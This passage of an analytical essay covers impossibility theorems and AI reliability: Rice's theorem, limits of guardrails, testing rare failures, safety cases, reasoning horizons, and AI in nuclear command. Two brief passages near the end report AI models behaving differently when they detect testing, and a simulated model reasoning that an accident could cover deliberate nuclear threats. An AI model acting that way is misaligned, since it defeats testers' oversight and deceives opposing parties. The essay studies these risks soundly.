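If $A$ returned "always stops", it would be wrong. An accurate $A$ therefore never returns that answer, so the program always stops. Anyone who trusts $A$ can work this out, but $A$ can't give the correct answer. The result extends to other kinds of behaviour, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state. It also applies when time is limited. For any time limit $T$, there is a question about whether a program stops within $T$ steps whose answer has a short proof, but $A$ can't answer it without running for almost $T$ steps itself.

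The result depends on a very strict definition of "human-level", under which a single unsolved problem disqualifies a system. No individual person would meet this standard, because everyone fails to solve some problems that others have solved. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, but they reply that general-purpose systems may well encounter programs that call those same systems. Training a new version of $A$ to handle the troublesome program helps only temporarily, because someone can write another program about the new version.

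The argument also applies to people. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop, then runs forever if she says yes and stops otherwise. If Alice is never wrong, she can't say yes, although colleagues who trust her know that the program will stop. A second AI system that trusted $A$ could likewise answer the question that $A$ can't. The proof therefore shows a difference between a judge and outside observers, whether they are people or machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior, and they distinguish their result from an older argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human insight surpasses any machine. A standard objection to that older argument is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

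In practice, a user can reject any program for which the system outputs "don't know". This excludes some harmless programs but lets no dangerous ones through.

### A proof about the wrong property

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) aims to show that nobody can build guardrails for a language model that block every forbidden request. The argument uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the text $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".

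Suppose a checker could verify a proof of such a statement for a very large $n$. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one, and output the text $x$ that the proof was about. This program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number $n$, which takes about 20 bits if $n$ is a million. It would therefore be a short program that outputs $x$, which contradicts the proof. So there are true statements of this form that the checker can never verify.

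The theorem doesn't support Vassilev's inference that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. Whether a filter blocks a prompt doesn't depend on how short a program can output that prompt. If a request for bomb-making instructions is followed by a million random letters, it may be impossible to prove that no short program outputs the text, but a filter can still block it because of its first line. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, even though no attack can get past such a filter.

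The conclusion may still be true of useful filters, but successful attacks are better evidence for it than this theorem. Großmann cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that is more relevant because it is about filtering. They construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, though the result covers only models built for the proof. Vassilev also describes AI systems as limited "in ways similar to humans", so the theorem gives no reason to replace an automatic filter with a human one.

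### Are the hard cases rare?

The programs in these proofs are contrived, so a tester might seldom meet a case it can't handle. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved something like this for one standard model of computing. As programs in that model get larger, the share for which a simple method can solve the halting problem approaches 100 per cent.

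The reason is trivial. In this model, a machine moves back and forth along a tape that has an end on one side, and nearly all random programs make it run off that end before it repeats a state or stops normally. The argument fails if the tape has no end, and Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory.

Valmari shows that in many other cases the share of hard programs doesn't shrink to zero. In one type of language, where programs can carry densely packed data, every tester must eventually output "don't know" on a fixed share of programs above zero. The most common programming languages don't pack data densely enough for that proof to apply. Valmari also shows that every tester fails on infinitely many programs, although some tester can handle any given program, because one can always add the right answer for that program to a tester.

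All these results count every program of a given size as equally likely, much as the "no free lunch" theorems count every problem equally. Programmers don't write programs at random, so neither kind of result can show how often a tester would fail on the programs people use. The only way to find out is to run the tester on those programs.

### Building something that can be proved

A better reply to Rice's theorem is that engineers seldom need a test that works for all programs. They can instead build a program whose behaviour they can prove. For example, if every loop in a program repeats a fixed number of times, the program always stops. The encyclopedia article *Rice's theorem* describes two versions of this approach. Programmers can add information that proves a program correct, or write it in a restricted form that makes checking possible. Users then accept only programs that pass the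 check. They will reject some good programs, but that is often a small loss.

Such proofs still depend on assumptions. *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (Paulson, 2025) points out that a proof about a chip's design treats the chip as perfectly digital, while real silicon can overheat or respond too slowly. Engineers could model the hardware in more and more detail, down to particle physics, but the result would still be a model.

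This approach is harder to use with large neural networks, because developers train them instead of writing their rules one by one. Rice's theorem therefore matters most to people who have to accept programs from strangers, or who hope for a single test that can certify any AI system. It matters much less to an engineer who can choose a simpler design.

### What the theorems are good for

Impossibility theorems can save engineers from wasted work. In 1985, every asynchronous protocol in use for database transactions seemed to have a period in which one slow computer could hold up all the others. Fischer and colleagues proved that no protocol of the same kind could avoid this, so researchers could change the assumptions instead of looking for a cleverer one. Brooker, an engineer who had worked on Amazon's cloud services, recalls in *Distributed Consensus* (2014) thinking such proofs were less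 important than proofs that something can be done, until a survey of the field showed their value. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) argues that they also help researchers direct their efforts and manage risks.

Impossibility theorems can also show that reasonable requirements can't all be met at once. Suppose three officials rank plans A, B and C for a forest. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting can't rank the plans. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of conditions that most people would consider fair.

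*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) compares the assumptions of an impossibility theorem to the dials of a combination lock. A forest service that needs a decision can change one of the assumptions, for example by having officials score the plans instead of ranking them. It can also change its goal and look only for a plan that everyone can accept. The theorem shows that at least one assumption has to change, but the forest service has to decide which.

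*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, extends this idea by treating impossibility results as design specifications. To qualify as a specification, a result must give a boundary that engineers can calculate, the performance lost by crossing it, and a rule for what to do there. Guo presents 16 such specifications for AI.

The main example concerns how many steps of reasoning a language model can carry out before its accuracy collapses. In 12 models, Guo estimates this "horizon" at between 19 and 31 steps. For a model with $L$ layers and an internal width of $d$, the fitted formula is

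$$d^* \approx 2.74 \, \ln L \, \sqrt{\ln d}.$$

A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has a horizon of about 27 steps, and doubling the layers would raise it to about 33. Guo's rule is to let the model reason alone on tasks up to the horizon, add repeated checks for tasks up to twice that length, and hand longer tasks to another tool, such as a planning program.

This is a practical rule, but its numbers come from measurements, not from the impossibility proof. The theorem limits only how fast the horizon can grow with model size, and the 2.74 comes from fitting a curve to the 12 models. The loss beyond the horizon also contains an unspecified constant. For the 32-layer model at 54 steps, the formula caps accuracy at 92 per cent if the constant is 1 and at 42 per cent if it is 10.

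Guo also proves, under an assumption about the type of task, that further training can recover only a limited share of the lost accuracy. In an experiment at twice the horizon, training on 5,000 ideal solutions recovered 3.2 percentage points, while a rival explanation predicted a recovery of at least 30 per cent. The result is stronger evidence against the rival explanation than for the theorem. If the constant in the theorem's bound is 1, training could recover up to half of the loss at this depth, so a recovery of 30 per cent would also have been consistent with the theorem.

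Guo's example of a compliance assistant shows that a model can be unreliable well inside its horizon. If each step in a 12-step legal question has a 3 per cent chance of error, the whole answer is wrong about 31 per cent of the time. In theory, repeated checks should reduce this to 3.2 per cent, but the measured figure was 4.7 per cent because the checks tended to make the same mistakes.

Guo's limit applies to a long chain of reasoning inside one model. Meyerson and colleagues' voting system made a million moves without such a chain, so a system can get past the horizon without handing the task to a different tool.

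## What should engineers aim for when failure cannot be ruled out?

Engineers who can't rule out a failure can still decide how often they will accept it. In mature fields, they set a tolerable rate for each kind of failure, with lower rates for failures that would do more harm.

### Setting a tolerable rate

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe grade failures of aircraft systems by their effects.

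| Grade | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one catastrophe from system failures in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it, which leaves one in a billion hours for each. They also require that no single fault, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

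The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024. If the average flight lasts two and a half hours, that is 100 million flight hours. The regulators' figures would allow about ten catastrophes in that time from system failures alone, which is more than the seven fatal accidents from all causes, including weather and pilot error.

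Online services tolerate far more failure. Their engineers often set a target for availability and treat the downtime it allows as an "error budget", an idea that Google popularised.

| Availability target | Outage allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

New software is a common cause of outages, so teams use an error budget, the amount of downtime their target allows, to decide how much risk to take with releases. A 99.9 per cent target allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. If a bad release takes the service offline for 30 minutes, the team has 13 minutes left for the month. Once it has used those, it stops adding features and works on reliability. A team that never uses its budget may be releasing improvements too slowly.

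An error budget counts one 43-minute outage the same as 2,600 one-second outages, although users may hardly notice the short ones. It also suits only failures people can recover from. But a team can find out within a month whether it has met its target, which an aircraft maker can't do.

### Why testing can't show one in a billion

If a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $\lambda$, a tester who sees no failures needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent:

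$$e^{-\lambda T} \leq 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \geq \frac{3.0}{\lambda}.$$

Showing through testing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century, and a single failure would mean starting the demonstration again.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined the ways engineers had hoped to avoid such tests. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over the first six bugs. If the trend had continued, the program would have met an aviation-style target after 23 bugs. But each bug is rarer than the one before, so it takes longer to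 find. For the six programs in the paper's data, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Faster testing helps only if a system normally receives few inputs. By one calculation, a system that gets one input a day would need about 16 months of testing if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. A flight control system gets at least ten inputs a second, so testers can't run through its working life much faster than real time.

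Combining separately written programs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing still has a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. Testers who saw none and assumed independence would probably conclude that the pair was a thousand times safer than it is.

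Butler and Finelli predicted that disasters would become more frequent unless engineers changed how they designed and checked such software. Airline accidents have become rarer since. This doesn't refute their argument about the limits of testing, because a system can be extremely reliable even if nobody can demonstrate it by testing.

### What fills the gap

Engineers have to combine several kinds of evidence. In design analysis, they work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If the individual faults are independent and common enough to measure, engineers can calculate the probability of each combination. Proofs can rule out certain software errors completely, as long as their assumptions hold.

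Operating history adds evidence from real use, but less than people tend to expect. Suppose an engineer starts out thinking that every failure rate is equally likely. After a system has run for $t$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-2\lambda t}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Ten years without a failure therefore justify only even odds of ten more. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. A past record also becomes much weaker evidence when conditions change. The first Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up sideways speed faster, which produced a number too large for the software to handle, and the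 rocket broke up within a minute of launch in 1996.

A safety case organizes the evidence into a structured argument. It starts with a claim, such as "a blinded camera will not make the car leave its lane", and divides it into smaller claims. One might be that the car detects the loss within a fifth of a second, and another that it can then stop safely. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, so a critic can see which one is weak.

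The value of a safety case depends on how well people check it. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption instead of using it to test whether the assumption was true.

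### Preparing for the failures that remain

If some failures will get past every check, engineers also have to limit the effects of those failures. The table lists example measures for a lane-keeping car and a new problem that each can cause.

| Measure | In the car | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Brakes stronger than normal driving needs | Drivers may use up the margin by going faster |
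| Detection | A monitor compares the camera with radar | False alarms brake the car for no reason |
| Safe fallback | The car slows down and stops | Another car may hit it from behind |
| Isolation | The music player can't send commands to the steering | Separate systems may lack information they need |
| Recovery | A frozen computer restarts within a second | Restarts can hide a fault that is getting worse |
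| Limited reach | Lane keeping can turn the wheel only slightly | It can't steer round a sudden obstacle |

False alarms can be frequent even when the detector is very accurate. A monitor that checks the camera ten times a second makes 864,000 checks a day. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, a car running 24 hours a day would brake needlessly almost every day. The designer could require three alarms in a row before braking, but the car would then react to a real fault two tenths of a second later.

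Backups can also fail without anyone noticing, because they are seldom in use. Suppose a backup generator breaks about once in ten years. If its owner tests it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the generator is out of order about 5 per cent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent, making the same generator roughly twelve times less likely to be broken when the owner needs it.

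Safeguards sometimes cause failures themselves. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software and crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly, so people had to repair them by hand. If the company had first sent the update to 1% of its customers, it could have found the fault after about 85,000 crashes. However, staged releases delay protection against new attacks, so a security company might be tempted to skip them.

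### A fast response and a slow one

In *Still No Free Lunch*, Wallace recommends using the immune system as a model for artificial systems. Innate immunity responds to an infection within hours but treats many invaders alike. Adaptive immunity takes days to produce cells and antibodies suited to the particular invader, and some of those cells remain to fight it next time. Wallace thinks artificial systems badly need an equivalent, with a rapid "implanted" response followed by a more detailed "learned" one.

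Engineers already combine a fast, simple response with a slower diagnosis in some systems. A circuit breaker follows a simple rule to cut the current in a fraction of a second, and an electrician later finds the cause of the fault. Similarly, a car could have a built-in rule to brake for any large object ahead. If the manufacturer then studied the recordings and found that the car had braked for a shadow, it could correct the software in every car.

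The two responses suit different problems. The fast one has to be simple, so it will often react unnecessarily. The slow one can be more accurate but comes too late for the first victim. A learned response can also be wrong, as when the immune system learns to attack healthy tissue.

Adding a slow response does little harm if the fast one can act without it, as a circuit breaker can trip before an electrician arrives. Wallace remarks in an appendix to the same paper that multiple levels of control are "decidedly counterproductive" under fog, friction and skilled opposition, but in that calculation every decision has to pass through all the levels. The recommendation is sensible, though it rests more on the analogy and on engineering experience than on Wallace's equations, which don't compare a system that has both responses with one that has only the fast one.

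### Reliable once, or reliable every time?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models solve easy problems, whereas most tests of AI have measured how hard a problem a model can solve. A typical question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

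Those five models solved every group when they had several tries, so they could do the tasks, but not every time. Their errors seem to cluster in certain questions. If passing a group takes four right answers to each of four variants, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would pass only $0.97^{16}$, or 61 per cent, of the groups, and the actual figure was much higher. Across the 18 models, 73 per cent of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A developer could, for example, send visual questions to a different tool or to a person.

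These error rates don't represent everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and failing it would seem absurd. They also gave the models no outside tools. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, models made significant progress on the test in the six months before its release.

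Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a task has $n$ steps that each succeed independently with probability $p$, and any error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 4.8% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

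A model that does well on single questions can therefore be too unreliable for a task of a hundred steps, unless something catches its errors. Suppose each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and a checker finds and repairs 95 per cent of the errors. Only one step in 2,000 is then left with an error, and a task of 100 steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent without the checker. To match this without a checker, the developer would have to cut the model's error rate to a twentieth.

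The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that leading AI systems struggled in February 2026 to recover from basic errors in long workflows. It also found that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Butler and Finelli didn't have to consider this problem, since their calculations assume that a program behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently in use, even a very long test may be a poor guide to its failure rate there.

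### Should AI have a role in nuclear command?

Wallace applies the theory to the systems that warn of a nuclear attack, help leaders decide how to respond and carry their orders. *Still No Free Lunch* argues that AI control of these systems "merely shifts, obscures, and obfuscates failure modes", so the use of AI there should be constrained by the precautionary principle. Under this principle, when an action might cause grave harm, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protective measures.

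Wallace criticizes Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), who describe the parts of nuclear command systems that handle warning, decision support and targeting in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. Wallace quotes their claim that because these parts are tightly coupled, AI "can simultaneously enhance multiple aspects" of the whole. They are writing about AI assisting these systems, while Wallace objects to AI controlling them. They first drafted the paper, a primer, for a workshop on the risks and opportunities of AI in nuclear command. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes the exercise, in which participants considered four possible futures, including one called "AI Arms Race".

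Wallace still has a good argument against that passage. Tight coupling would spread errors as well as improvements from one part to the others. If the same model interpreted the radar data, summarised the situation for the president and suggested targets, one mistake could distort all three, and the president would have no independent way to notice it.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that existing nuclear warning systems use partly automated technology to detect and track missiles, and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. Whether this would make war less likely depends on how people respond to it. Suppose the sensors produce one convincing false alarm a year, and officers recognise 99 per cent of these alarms as false. Engineers then add an AI system that independently filters out 90 per cent of false alarms before they reach the officers.

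| Arrangement | Share of remaining false alarms that officers recognise | A false alarm gets past everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 99% | Once in 100 years |
| With AI, officers equally careful | 99% | Once in 1,000 years |
| With AI, officers less careful | 90% | Once in 100 years |
| With AI, officers rely on it heavily | 50% | Once in 20 years |

The same AI system can make the arrangement ten times safer or five times more dangerous. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear military command, found that over-reliance on automated tools can weaken professional judgement. It concludes that staff must keep the skills to challenge a machine's output and to work without the machine. No published figures from nuclear command show which row of the table is realistic, and the officers would face too few real alarms for anyone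 to learn this from experience.

A mistake may also be hard to correct once the other side has seen it. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises between AI models, in which 86 per cent of matches included an accidental escalation. The simulation was designed to produce accidents, so this figure does not measure how often the models make mistakes. But neither side could tell the other's accidents from deliberate moves, and one model reasoned that its own accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats. People in a real crisis could at least telephone the other side, though it might not believe them.

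Some governments may want automation despite the risk, because a system that nobody can call off could help them frighten an opponent. Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian news report, describes an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 citizens read about a Russian threat to use nuclear weapons if NATO defended Estonia. The politicians were about 9 per cent more likely to support backing down when an automated system would carry out the threat than when people controlled it. Most participants didn't change their position.

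### What inevitability adds

Wallace's theorem-based argument can't settle this dispute, because it applies equally to the officers, the president and the computers they already use. Sagan's archival research shows that Air Force officers tampered with missiles, so a system without AI could still fail. Choosing between people, machines and a combination of the two requires comparing how often each fails, whether people and machines fail on the same occasions, and whether anyone can correct the mistake in time.

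Schwartz and Horowitz point out that during the Cold War, warning systems several times reported attacks that weren't happening, and human judgement prevented a possible catastrophe. This is good evidence that people can catch errors made by machines, but weaker evidence of how reliably they do so, because no comparable record would exist if someone had judged wrongly.

The case for precaution is strongest where a mistake is irreversible and no one can test the system under realistic conditions. Both are true of a decision to launch nuclear weapons, so there are good reasons to keep AI from making it, whether or not Wallace's mathematics is right. These reasons apply less to a tool that checks sensors for faults in peacetime, when officers have hours to examine the result. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* reports that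 countries are already integrating AI without adequate safeguards, and calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its systems for ways they could fail. Such reviews would be useful whichever side is right about AI, because they would also cover the people and the older machines.

### When "inevitable" becomes an excuse

British safety law requires those responsible for a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep reducing it until the next improvement would take money, time or trouble grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This is a more useful standard than perfection, which no complex system can meet. Whether a company has met the legal standard depends on which precautions were available. If its product kills someone, the fact that some risk would always have remained doesn't show that the death was unavoidable, and it is no defence for leaving out a cheap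 precaution.

Following standards may not be enough either. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure the reliability of some software, though probably not all. Because measurement isn't practical in every case, standards are unlikely to require it. A company that only follows the standard may therefore miss an improvement that measurement would have revealed.

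Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. Each aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but the software used only one at a time. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, so its safety analysis didn't treat the failure as catastrophic.

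With thousands of aircraft in service for decades, some of these sensors were certain to fail. Boeing should therefore have made the software compare the two sensors' readings and switch off when they disagreed before the first aircraft entered service. It made this change only after the crashes.
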